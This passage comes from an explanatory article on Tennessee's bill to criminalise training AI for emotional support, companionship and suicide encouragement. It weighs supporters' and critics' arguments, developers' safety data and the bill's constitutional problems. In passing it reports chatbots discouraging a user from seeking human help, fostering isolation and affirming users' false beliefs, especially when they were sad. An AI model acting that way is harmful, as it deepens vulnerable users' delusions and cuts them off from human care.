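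Hebert may be right about engagement, but the bill did not mention it. A company could have rewarded its chatbot for every extra minute of conversation without committing the crime, as long as it trained the chatbot toward none of the eight prohibited aims. The bill did not cover customer support either, although Hebert says his crisis would have stopped if one reply had explained that the chatbot had made everything up and that he was safe. The clause closest to his experience prohibited training AI to encourage people to isolate themselves from family, friends or caregivers. He says ChatGPT "actively discouraged me from seeking human help", but a prosecutor would have had to prove that OpenAI knowingly trained it to do so, and nothing in his account suggests that.

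His story does support a different argument for the bill, though he did not make it. No mainstream company sets out to train a chatbot that drives people to suicide or paranoia. If these harms are by-products of training chatbots to be warm and agreeable, a law that bans only training for the harms themselves will convict almost nobody, and a legislature that wants to prevent them has to regulate the warmth. This is the best argument for the clauses on emotional support and companionship, which critics found absurd.

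Hebert still uses chatbots, and he told the podcast that he saw huge potential in one that works alongside a licensed therapist, who would set tasks for the patient and read the logs. He was discussing a different Tennessee bill, about advertising chatbots as therapy. SB 1493 would have made it a felony to train even this kind of tool to give emotional support. PPC Land raised the same problem, noting that researchers were studying chatbots that support patients between appointments.

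### Other supporters

Christopher Warner, the security expert NewsNation interviewed, argued that the state needed strict punishments as a deterrent. His examples involved criminal gangs, not chatbot companies. He said gangs use AI to gather information on a target, win the target's trust quickly or imitate a relative, sometimes to arrange a kidnapping. The bill could have reached a criminal who trained a voice model on recordings of someone's daughter, since that is training AI to simulate a human being, but not one who only used an existing chatbot to write the messages, since that involves no training. The people Warner wanted to deter already risk long sentences for kidnapping and fraud.

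*Tennessee Takes On AI*, an article in the student publication Vanderbilt Political Review, also backed the bill. It responds to the worry that the bill would hold back the technology by saying that it covered only AI developed with intent to harm. However, the filed text required knowledge, not intent, and five of the eight aims need not involve harm. The article also cites a forecast that AI will add up to 15% to GDP within a decade, but that isn't evidence about the effect of a Tennessee felony.

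Teaching Social Action's *AI Regulation Bill* lists the demands of a student group that wanted the bill passed. The group emphasized keeping vulnerable people away from AI that poses as a mental health professional and punishing those who program AI to encourage suicide or homicide. It did not defend the ban on companionship. In *AI Regulation Bill*, Griffin, Zinnanti and Vester (2026), three social work students at Belmont University in Nashville, came closer to defending the broad clauses. They presented the bill as a way to hold people accountable for unethically programming AI that gives emotional support, and were particularly concerned about marginalized and emotionally vulnerable people. In March, they mistakenly reported that lawmakers had already passed it.

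Neither PPC Land nor NewsNation named a clinicians' association, parents' organization or child-safety group that supported SB 1493. Such groups were active on chatbot issues elsewhere. The parents who testified in the US Senate in September 2025 wanted safety testing, which the bill did not require.

### Gurevich, Ball and Tan

Elena Gurevich, the lawyer who questioned the bill's definitions on the day Massey introduced it, also doubted that a ban on training could work. PPC Land quoted her comparing it to "trying to hold water with a sieve". TACIR notes that even the technology's developers cannot fully predict it, which fits her comparison.

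The word "knowingly" partly addresses her objection, since a developer would probably not have been guilty because of a side effect it had not trained for. But that would have protected companies mainly from charges over the worst outcomes, because a chatbot that consoles a widow is usually doing what its developer intended.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan earlier in 2025, said in a December 26 post that the bill would punish training a model to "provide emotional support through open-ended conversations with a user" with 15 to 25 years in prison. That range is correct for a first offender, but the quotation leaves out the word "including" before "through", which makes the clause sound narrower than it was.

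A supporter could argue that only the threat of prison would get a large AI company's attention, since executives can treat a fine as a cost of business but cannot pass a prison term on to shareholders. This argument has some merit, but criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does, and a threat works best on people who can tell what is forbidden. An engineer could understand a ban on training a chatbot to encourage suicide but could not know how much sympathy amounted to "emotional support", so the safe response would have been to avoid the whole subject. Deterrence also does not require the same penalty for all eight clauses. The legislature could have kept the Class A penalty for the suicide and homicide clauses and chosen a lower class, or a civil fine, for the others.

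Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, used the bill to argue for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In a December 27 post, he called the bill a case study in the idiocy that would destroy American innovation, especially at small firms. He wrote that startups, unlike big tech, can't afford "the army of lawyers."

The lawsuit provisions support his point about small firms. Ten successful plaintiffs could have collected $1.5 million in fixed damages without proving any loss, which would bankrupt many start-ups but barely affect Google. The criminal provisions support his point less clearly, because they might have applied to the large company that supplied a model but not to a start-up that only wrote a system prompt for it. However, the supplier would probably have responded by banning companion products in its contracts, and the start-up would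 have lost its business anyway.

Tan's larger conclusion doesn't follow from the example, because Congress can draft bills badly too. Ball, another of the bill's best-known critics, replied that Tan should offer serious concessions if he wanted preemption. He cited as a model a proposal by US Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that combined a national standard with protections for children and other groups. He complained that Tan's side had so far offered only "11th hour backroom attempts to ram through preemption", with almost no safeguards in return.

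### The bill and mainstream chatbots

The National Law Review, which mainly publishes articles contributed by lawyers, conceded in a February article that the bans on encouraging suicide and homicide were uncontroversial. But it argued that the bill would also criminalize core features of virtually every major chatbot, including ordinary conversation and voice, and that companies would have to stop training such models and withdraw them. It added that because developers train one model for the whole country, a single state could force them to remove or cripple a product everywhere.

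Readers can check much of this against the developers' own documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training them. It says that Claude can provide emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties to its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Both companies also train their models to refuse help with violence and to steer suicidal users toward people who can help.

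The table compares these policies with the eight clauses of Tennessee's *House Bill 1455* (2026). It covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as they were in early 2026, not apps sold as companions.

| What the clause prohibited training AI to do | Did developers train leading assistants to do it? | How sure the reading is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encourage or support suicide | No. They trained against it, with some failures | High |
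| 2. Encourage or support criminal homicide | No. They trained against it, with some failures | High |
| 3. Provide emotional support | Yes | High on the facts; moderate on whether brief sympathy is enough |
| 4. Develop an emotional relationship or act as a companion | Partly. They trained for warmth and against exclusive attachment | Low, because "companion" has no definition |
| 5. Act as a licensed health professional, or give information as if it were one | Not to claim a licence, but to answer detailed health questions | Moderate; "as if" could cover a confident answer |
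| 6. Act as a sentient human, or mirror human interaction so that a person could feel friendship | Not to claim to be human, but to converse much as people do | Moderate; depends on whose feelings count |
| 7. Encourage isolation, or the handing over of financial or other sensitive information | Not isolation. Some do ask for personal details in order to help | High on isolation; low on "sensitive information" |
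| 8. Simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice or mannerisms | Yes for voice; arguable for text | High for voice; low for text |

The bans on encouraging suicide, homicide and isolation from family would not have applied to the leading assistants, at least if courts read the offence as covering the purpose of the training. The bans matched the conduct that alarmed the public, but they would have applied to very few developers, for the reason given above.

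Anthropic's document comes close to stating the aim prohibited by the emotional support clause in the bill's own words. The "knowingly" requirement would have been no obstacle to prosecution, because the company had published what it knew. The clause on simulating a human being has a similar effect on voice modes. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, it advertised speech that could laugh, sing and express emotion, which are ordinarily considered human mannerisms. The bill expressly listed voice and made no exception for chatbots that disclose they are machines, though a developer might argue that a chatbot that does so is not simulating a human being.

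The National Law Review overstated its case about text chatbots when it moved from saying that they simulate human conversation to saying that they simulate a human being. A chatbot that writes fluent English and says it is an AI when asked is not obviously simulating a human being. The words "appearance, voice, or other mannerisms" suggest that the drafters were thinking of chatbots that imitate a person. The clause on mirroring human interaction better supports the article's argument, because it applied to a way of conversing rather than to pretending to be human.

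The companionship clause is the hardest to judge. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face tested four models with 368 messages of the kind people send to companions, and found that the replies encouraged the relationship more often than they set limits on it. This does not establish that the developers trained the models to behave this way, and the developers' written policies partly suggest otherwise.

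The article was right that a company that trained an assistant to console people and speak in a lifelike voice had reason to take the bill seriously, since violating one clause was enough for a felony charge. Its conclusion that companies would have to give up conversational models altogether was less convincing. They could have kept text chat and removed the expressive voice and the training on sympathy, though they would still have faced some risk under the clause on human-like interaction. The resulting chatbot would have been worse, particularly for people in distress.

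### Can training leave companionship out?

The National Law Review also argued that developers cannot train a model to converse while "selectively excluding abstract use cases such as companionship or advice seeking". If that were true, anyone developing a chatbot would know they were also building a companion, and the bill would effectively ban chatbots.

The claim is true of what a model can do, because post-training can make affectionate replies less likely but mostly doesn't remove the ability to write them. A determined user can often get such replies by asking for a role-play, and anyone with the parameters can train the model to give them again. But the claim is too strong about how a chatbot normally behaves, which a developer can change a good deal.

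OpenAI published the most relevant measurements on October 27, 2025, after an update to GPT-5. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and written descriptions of good and bad replies for several kinds of sensitive conversation, including those with signs of emotional reliance, meaning that a user was becoming exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the cost of relationships, well-being or obligations. It then trained the model toward the good replies. OpenAI estimated that bad replies to emotionally reliant users fell by about 80% in actual use. Experts compared answers to 507 difficult conversations and found 42% fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 97% of the new model's replies were rated acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version.

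These figures differ because they cover different conversations and compare different models. All of them come from the company that made the product and defined what counted as a good reply. The experts also agreed with one another on what a good reply was only 71% to 77% of the time.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to more than 98% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. Longer conversations were harder for the model. In the most difficult test, it took over a real conversation that an older version of Claude had started, and had to change course partway through.

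| Developer's test | Acceptable replies, earlier model | Acceptable replies, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: difficult conversations showing emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| OpenAI: difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Anthropic: long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 56% | 86% |
| Anthropic: taking over a real conversation midway | 36% | About 70% |

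The improvements took months (Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.1, dates from August 2025), so a company is wrong to say it can do nothing about attachment or bad replies to suicidal users. The remaining failures matter too. In Anthropic's tests, the newer model still fell short in about one in seven long conversations and in nearly a third of those it took over midway. According to the families' lawsuits, most of the harm occurred in long conversations.

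None of this would have complied with the bill, because OpenAI was not trying to train emotional support out of the model. In one of its published examples, a user says they would rather talk to an AI than to real people. The preferred reply thanks the user warmly and explains that the chatbot is there to add to the good things people provide, not to replace them. Most clinicians would probably call that a sensible answer. But it is also emotional support, which OpenAI knowingly trained its model to give, so a prosecutor could have used the company's best evidence of responsible training to support a felony charge.

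An experiment published in 2025 by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that a developer could also remove much of a chatbot's sympathy. They fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer, which raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering medical questions and rejecting false claims. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user was sad. When the researchers trained some models to be colder instead, accuracy did not suffer in the same way, so a developer can make a model less warm without ruining it. The result also gives supporters of the bill a better argument than most of those they used, because it links warmth itself to confirming what a troubled person already believes.

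Lonely people can grow attached even to a curt chatbot, so a cold style would not rule out companionship. To be safe under the bill, a developer might have added a filter to detect personal conversations and end them. Suppose that 2% of messages come from people seeking companionship, and that the filter catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would stop 19,000 of the 20,000 companionship messages. It would also stop 19,600 of the other 980,000, so slightly more than half of the messages it stopped would be about something else. A stricter filter would miss fewer companionship messages but stop more of the others, such as questions about how to arrange a funeral.

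The critics' safety argument is strongest for users who are not in crisis. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, a general argument against heavy-handed chatbot laws, points out that many such people use chatbots for help with anxiety, depression and relationships. A developer afraid of prosecution would probably have its chatbot give them a phone number and stop talking. Supporters could fairly answer that a hotline is better than a chatbot that agrees with a delusion. But a hotline may be worse than a chatbot that listens, asks whether the person is safe and encourages a call to a friend, and the bill did not count building such a chatbot in a developer's favor.

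Users also push developers toward warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, and it soon made GPT-5 friendlier. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, two days after the National Law Review's article. OpenAI said only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that was hundreds of thousands of people.

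## Whether the felony could have stood in court

No court ruled on the original bill, because the legislature removed the felony before it could take effect. If it had passed, a chatbot company or a trade association would probably have asked a federal judge to block it before July 1, 2026, as technology companies have done with many state laws on social media. The challengers would have argued mainly that it violated the First Amendment and was too vague. Companies in other states could also have disputed Tennessee's power to regulate training done elsewhere, and the federal government might have supported them.

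### Training as speech

Tennessee's lawyers would probably have begun by arguing that the bill did not restrict speech. A developer finishes training a chatbot before it writes anything to the public, and training consists of a computer adjusting billions of numbers that nobody reads. States also routinely regulate how companies make dangerous products.

The weakness in this argument is that the bill would have made the same computation legal or criminal depending on what the finished chatbot would communicate. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, the US Supreme Court saw no difference between regulating the creation of speech and regulating its distribution. A judge would likewise treat a state ban on printing presses built to print sympathy cards as a restriction on the cards.

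Developers could also have cited *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't exchange ideas by reading a language model's parameters, so developers would have done better to argue that the bill restricted what chatbots write.

That argument depends on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Judge Anne Conway considered that question in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death. The company cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons, Courthouse News reported, and argued that the medium made no difference. Garcia's lawyers answered that a chatbot has no intentions and so expresses nothing. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First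 Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company replied that its characters produce "pure speech", and that a court doesn't need to look for an intended message in such speech.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech". Legal Newsline quotes her faulting the defendants for not explaining why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* reported that she also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". The company lost its motion on this point but could still raise the argument later in the case.

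*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the free-market think tank AEI, called the ruling wrong, and the free-speech group FIRE called the judge's analysis cursory. FIRE also pointed out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal this kind of decision immediately. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the ruling. A judge has since let Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate proceed with its suit against OpenAI, but neither ruling binds courts in Tennessee. Both suits sought damages for deaths, whereas the bill would have banned some training even if it harmed no one.

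Higher courts seem more likely than not to protect at least some chatbot output. The Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive foreign political mail, without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights. A lonely user's interest in reading a chatbot's reply is fairly similar. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a 2024 concurrence that the First Amendment might not protect a platform's choices if its owners left those choices to an AI system.

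Her point matters less for a company that decides in detail how its chatbot should behave. The documents Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their training would have helped prosecutors prove knowledge, but would also have helped the companies show that people had chosen what the chatbots express.

### Encouraging suicide

Even if training counts as speech, the First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime. A robber, for example, cannot defend a written demand for money as free expression. This exception is the main reason the clause on encouraging suicide would have been easier to defend than most of the others.

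The best-known case is *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), in which Massachusetts's highest court upheld a young woman's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. She had pressed her boyfriend, mostly by text message, to kill himself, and he did. The court said it was punishing "reckless or wanton words causing death", as quoted in Lexipol's *No Free Speech Right to Encourage Suicide*. Whalen explains that the judges treated her messages as integral to the crime.

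That reasoning is harder to apply to the Tennessee bill. *Carter* involved a death, and manslaughter was already a crime whether committed with words or a weapon. The bill required no death, and the only crime was the training itself. A legislature can't remove protection from speech simply by criminalizing it and then calling it integral to that crime, or the exception would allow every kind of censorship.

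The Minnesota Supreme Court decided a closer case in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). A former nurse had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of Minnesota's law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, partly because suicide was no longer a crime there, so the speech was not integral to a crime. It left the ban on assisting suicide in place. The Tennessee clause used "encourage", one of the two words the Minnesota court rejected, and added the broader phrase "or otherwise support".

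Tennessee courts came close to this question in the case of Hayden Berkebile, an Indiana man who spent months encouraging a Knoxville woman to act out suicide for his sexual pleasure. In September 2019, she killed herself while on a video call with him. Prosecutors spent two days reading the jury thousands of the pair's Facebook messages. The jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, and he received a two-year sentence.

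The Tennessee Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the conviction by two votes to one in *State of Tennessee v. Hayden Jennings Berkebile*. Easter (2024) wrote for the majority that a jury could find the woman's death a natural and probable consequence of what Berkebile had done. Nobody had a recording of the call, but the majority thought the earlier messages were enough. Berkebile also argued that the First Amendment barred a conviction based on words alone. The majority did not analyze this defence, holding that he had waived it by not raising it before his appeal.

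The dissenting judge, McMullen (2024), would have acquitted him. She wrote that no Tennessee law made it a crime to persuade someone to commit suicide, and that until the legislature passed one, "words alone cannot serve as the basis for a criminal conviction". She noted that 42 states had laws against coercing suicide as of 2021. She was interpreting the homicide statute and did not decide whether such a law would be constitutional.

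In February 2025 the Tennessee Supreme Court agreed to hear Berkebile's appeal. Its *Supreme Court Appeals Pending Cases* (2025) lists two issues in the case, causation and whether Tennessee had jurisdiction over messages sent from another state, and neither concerns the First Amendment. By December 1 the case was no longer on the list, and Hall Approved, a free legal archive, includes no decision in it among the court's 37 opinions of 2025. The appeal seems to have ended without a ruling on the merits, which leaves Tennessee without an authoritative answer on speech and suicide.

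The suicide clause would have filled part of the gap that McMullen described, but only for AI. If the majority was right, a man who talked a woman into suicide would still have faced a short sentence for negligent homicide.

Tennessee could still have defended the clause without relying on the exception for speech integral to crime. A law that restricts speech because of its content survives strict scrutiny if the state proves that it has a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing suicide is clearly a compelling interest, and a company loses little of value if the law forbids it to train a product to urge its users to die.

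The words "otherwise support" are harder to defend. They might have covered a model that a right-to-die group trained to explain and defend Oregon's assisted-dying law. A court could have avoided this by reading the clause to cover only training a chatbot to press particular people toward suicide. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on "encouraging" illegal immigration by reading it to cover only intentional solicitation and assistance. With a similarly narrow reading, the suicide clause would have had a reasonable chance of surviving. So would the homicide clause, since murder is a crime and the law already punishes soliciting it.

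### Providing emotional support

Comforting someone is not a crime, so the state could not have defended the ban on emotional support under the exception for speech integral to crime. The ban would have had to pass strict scrutiny, and the state would have struggled to show that it was necessary.

The best argument for the clause is that warmth itself causes harm. The Oxford Internet Institute's experiment gives this some support, but it measured errors in a model's answers, not suicides or delusions among users. In the California video game case, the Supreme Court rejected studies showing a correlation between violent games and aggression, because the state had to show that the games caused harm. Tennessee would likewise have needed evidence that training chatbots for emotional support causes people to harm themselves.

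The clause also fit its purpose poorly. It would have applied to a hospital that trained a chatbot to reassure patients before surgery, but probably not to a companion app built with only a system prompt. A judge would have asked why Tennessee had not first tried measures that restrict less speech, such as requiring a crisis protocol, reminders that the user is talking to software, or limits for children.

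A version limited to children would have been easier to defend. States have more freedom to protect minors, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. But that decision depended on the state's established power to keep sexual material from children, and no court has recognized a similar power to keep emotional support from them. Tennessee would still have needed evidence of harm, though it could have cited the deaths of several teenagers.

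### Vagueness and overbreadth

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can apply it as they like. Judges apply this test more strictly to criminal laws than to civil ones, and more strictly still to laws that affect speech.

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court said that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. Under SB 1493, a prosecutor could have had every training example, every instruction to the raters and a signed confession from the engineer, and the jury would have known exactly what the company had done. The jury still might not have known whether a chatbot trained to say "that sounds hard" before answering a question about debt was providing emotional support.

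Tennessee could fairly have replied that "emotional support" is a common phrase, that housing regulators use it for support animals, and that the word "knowingly" protects people who misjudge what their product does. A Tennessee court could also have narrowed "emotional support" to sustained support of the kind a counsellor gives. Federal judges generally cannot narrow a state law in a way the state's own courts haven't, which is one reason companies would have preferred to sue in federal court.

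The word "knowingly" would have helped less than it seems to, because a developer can know what it is training a chatbot to do and still not know whether a sympathetic sentence falls under the law. The clause on friendship had an extra problem, because it depended on how an unspecified individual would feel. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against groups on the sidewalk who behaved in a way "annoying" to passers-by, because people differ in what annoys them. They also differ in what makes them feel that they could be friends with a machine.

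"Simulate a human being" is a clearer phrase. Most people would agree that a cloned voice that passes for real simulates a human being and that a spreadsheet assistant does not. Text chatbots fall somewhere in between, so the clause was partly vague, but its larger problem was overbreadth.

A law is overbroad if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what the state may legitimately ban. Unusually, courts can strike down an entire overbroad provision because of its effect on others, even if the state could punish the challenger's own speech, but they do so sparingly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required challengers to work out the full range of a law's applications and then compare the unconstitutional ones with the rest.

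The clause on simulating a human being could legitimately be used, for example, to prosecute someone who trains a voice model to impersonate a kidnapped daughter. But it also applied to digital actors in films, talking historical figures in museums, simulated patients for medical students, and synthetic voices for people who have lost their own. It made no exception for consent. Tennessee had already passed a narrower law in 2024, the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized imitation.

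The comparison is closer for emotional support. A companion app designed to keep a suicidal teenager talking is a serious concern, and some such apps might fall outside the First Amendment's protection. But leading general assistants also give emotional support, as do tools for nurses, students and people caring for relatives with dementia. Most of what the clause covered would therefore have been lawful if a person had said it, and a judge who accepted that chatbot output is speech would probably have found the clause overbroad.

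A court could have struck down that clause and kept the rest of the offence. Tennessee's code generally treats the parts of a statute as severable, so a court may remove an invalid part if the legislature would have passed the rest without it. The bill's numbered list would have made this easy, and the clauses on suicide and homicide could have survived on their own.

### Training done in other states

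Many of the best-known chatbot developers are based in California and train their models in data centers across the country. Tennessee could not easily have prosecuted most of that work. In April 2026 the state's highest court restated the old rule that a state's criminal law has no force outside its borders. The court's unanimous opinion, *State of Tennessee v. Ronald Matthew Lacy* (Campbell, 2026), described three situations in which a Tennessee statute gives the state's courts jurisdiction.

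The first situation is a crime committed in Tennessee. The Nashville start-up would have been in this position if it trained its companion locally. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably would have been too, since it trains its Grok models in Memphis and added animated companions to the Grok app in July 2025. The second situation is a crime that begins in Tennessee and ends elsewhere, such as when an engineer in Nashville starts a training run on computers in Oregon.

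The third situation, a crime that begins elsewhere and ends in Tennessee, is the relevant one for a company in San Francisco. Lacy was a Kentucky car broker who used texts and emails to persuade a Tennessee dealer to wire him $80,410 for a Mercedes that never arrived. The court held that a crime is ordinarily complete where its last element occurs. Tennessee's definition of theft includes bringing about a transfer of property, and the dealer had sent the money from Tennessee, so the state could prosecute Lacy even though he was in Kentucky.

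SB 1493 did not require the training to cause harm in Tennessee or anywhere else. The training itself completed the crime, so if a developer trained a chatbot in California, every element of the crime occurred there. Leaving out harm made the crime easier to prove but removed Tennessee's best basis for prosecuting companies in other states.

Berkebile never left Indiana, but Easter held that Tennessee had jurisdiction because his Facebook messages and video calls caused a death there. McMullen disagreed because, in her view, there was no crime to complete. Under either opinion, a developer whose crime was already complete in California would have had a good objection to Tennessee's jurisdiction.

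A prosecutor could have argued that the chatbot's behavior was a result of the training, so the crime was complete when the chatbot consoled or manipulated someone in Memphis. But the state would then have had to prove that the developer knew the training was reasonably certain to produce that behavior. This would have been easier to prove against a maker of romantic companion chatbots than against a company whose safeguards had failed.

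A prosecutor might also have argued that training is a continuing offence, because companies keep retraining their models on new conversations, including some with people in Tennessee. The state may prosecute a continuing offence as long as an essential element is present in Tennessee. According to Campbell, however, a court looks for a continuing course of conduct in the elements of the statute itself, and the bill's definition of training did not clearly include one. Collecting a Tennessean's messages is also not the same as training on them.

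A laboratory that publishes its model's parameters would have been even safer from prosecution. Tennessee's Court of Criminal Appeals held in 2006 that the state could not prosecute a man who sold fentanyl in Indiana to a buyer who took it in Tennessee and died. The seller had not aimed his conduct at Tennessee, and there was no evidence that he knew where the buyer was going. A laboratory usually knows even less about the people who download its models than the seller knew about his buyer.

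Even with jurisdiction, Tennessee would have had to bring the defendant to court in the state. A person who has never been in Tennessee is not a fugitive from it, so California's governor could generally have refused to extradite an engineer who had worked only in California. New York's governor refused a similar request from Louisiana in 2025 for a doctor accused of prescribing abortion pills across state lines. Companies can't avoid trial this way, but only people could have been sent to prison.

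The US Constitution also limits state laws through a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Companies' arguments under this doctrine used to be more promising than they are now.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid whenever it in practice controls business elsewhere. Tennessee could have argued that its bill treated local and outside developers alike and that companies always adjust national products to the rules of large or strict states.

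But the California law applied to pork sold in California, while the Tennessee bill applied to training even if no one offered the chatbot in Tennessee. The court in *Ross* distinguished California's law from one that directly regulates transactions in other states by people with no connection to the state that passed it. The legislature could have avoided most of the problem by banning companies from offering certain chatbots to people in Tennessee, regardless of where the chatbots were trained.

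Companies could also have argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive compared with its local benefit. *Ross* kept this test but left it hard for challengers to meet, although four justices thought the pork producers had alleged enough to continue their suit. The argument would have been strongest against a court order to shut down and retrain a chatbot nationwide.

### The executive order

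President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, the same day Representative Littleton filed the House version of the bill. In the order, he complains that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders, according to the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to National Law Review's *Trump Signs Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025).

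The executive order could not have voided the Tennessee felony by itself. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but this covers only the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorized. An executive order is mainly an instruction to the president's own officials. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas law without authority from Congress or a suitable treaty.

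The task force would therefore have had to sue Tennessee and persuade a judge that the law was already invalid. NT Lakis' *President Trump directs DOJ to challenge state AI regulation* lists the order's grounds for a challenge as interference with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, and any other unlawfulness. On the first, the court would again have had to apply *Ross*. The second would have been weak because no federal regulation clearly covered how developers train chatbots to treat their users. The third would have let the government raise the First Amendment, a much better argument, but one the companies could have made without the government's help.

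An existing federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, might also have helped the companies. It overrides state laws that hold an online service liable for content somebody else provided. But a chatbot generates its own replies, so the company that trained it would have had difficulty arguing that somebody else provided them. The argument would have been stronger for a service whose users write the characters, as many do on Character.AI.

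According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the order also places conditions on federal funding, including money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The order directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, to withhold part of the broadband money from states that have them. Tennessee's original allotment was about $813 million, but the condition covers only funds not needed for building networks.

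Legislators might have taken that threat more seriously than a lawsuit, but it also had legal limits. Conditions on federal grants must be clear and related to the grant's purpose, and an agency needs authority from Congress to impose them. Tennessee could have argued that a law about emotional support from chatbots has little to do with laying cable in rural counties. Even if the state had lost the money, the law would have stayed in force.

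Supporters of the bill could have pointed to the order's exception for child safety. The exception appears in the section of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that tells officials to draft a bill for Congress, and it stops them from proposing to override lawful state child-safety protections. It does not limit the task force's lawsuits or the funding conditions, although officials would have found it awkward to attack a child-safety law they had promised to spare. CBCF's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, overstates the exception by describing the order as permitting stricter state laws that protect children.

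The Tennessee bill fitted the child-safety exception poorly because the offence did not depend on the user's age. Its supporters could have said that a general ban protects children too, and that the deaths of teenagers had prompted much of the concern. But if a law covering all users counted as child safety because some of them are children, the exception would cover nearly any restriction on chatbots. A bill about training chatbots made for minors would have fitted much better.

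The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on AI on March 20, 2026, about a month before Tennessee dropped the felony. It would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, but it asked Congress to bar them from regulating AI development, which it considers inherently interstate, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for things that would be lawful without it. Making it a felony to train a chatbot to console people conflicts with both requests, since training is development and consoling people is lawful.

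An act of Congress along those lines would have overridden the Tennessee felony, which the executive order could not do. Congress does not appear to have passed one by early December 2026. State law remained the basis for most of the legal pressure on chatbot companies, including the suits by families and state attorneys general.

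## How the bill became a study, January to May 2026

Tennessee legislators normally file a bill in both chambers, and the two copies, called companion bills, go through separate committees. Before the final votes, one chamber substitutes the other's copy for its own so that both pass the same document. Representative Littleton filed HB 1455 on December 11, 2025, and Senator Massey filed SB 1493 a week later. The House worked on its own copy until April 23, 2026, when it took up the Senate's instead.

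The state constitution requires each chamber to pass a bill on three different days. The first two rounds are formalities that nearly every bill passes before the committees start work. The Senate passed SB 1493 on first consideration on January 13 and on second consideration the next day, then sent it to its Judiciary Committee. The House did the same with HB 1455, which went to the Criminal Justice Subcommittee.

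For the next two months, the bill gained sponsors but made little other progress. PolicyRisk's *Tennessee HB 1455*, a bill-tracking page, lists the twelve House members who eventually joined Littleton as sponsors. Ten were Republicans and two, Karen Camper and Justin Pearson, were Democrats. When the National Law Review wrote on February 11 that Tennessee might be "on the verge of enacting" the felony, no committee had yet put the bill on its calendar.

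### The committee votes

The Senate Judiciary Committee postponed the bill from March 23 to March 24, when it recommended passage "with amendment/s". Seven members voted yes, none voted no, and two were present but did not vote. The House subcommittee approved its copy 8 to 0 the next day. The full House Judiciary Committee delayed the bill twice, by about a week each time, and approved it 21 to 0 on April 14. Both House panels recommended the bill only if the House amended it.

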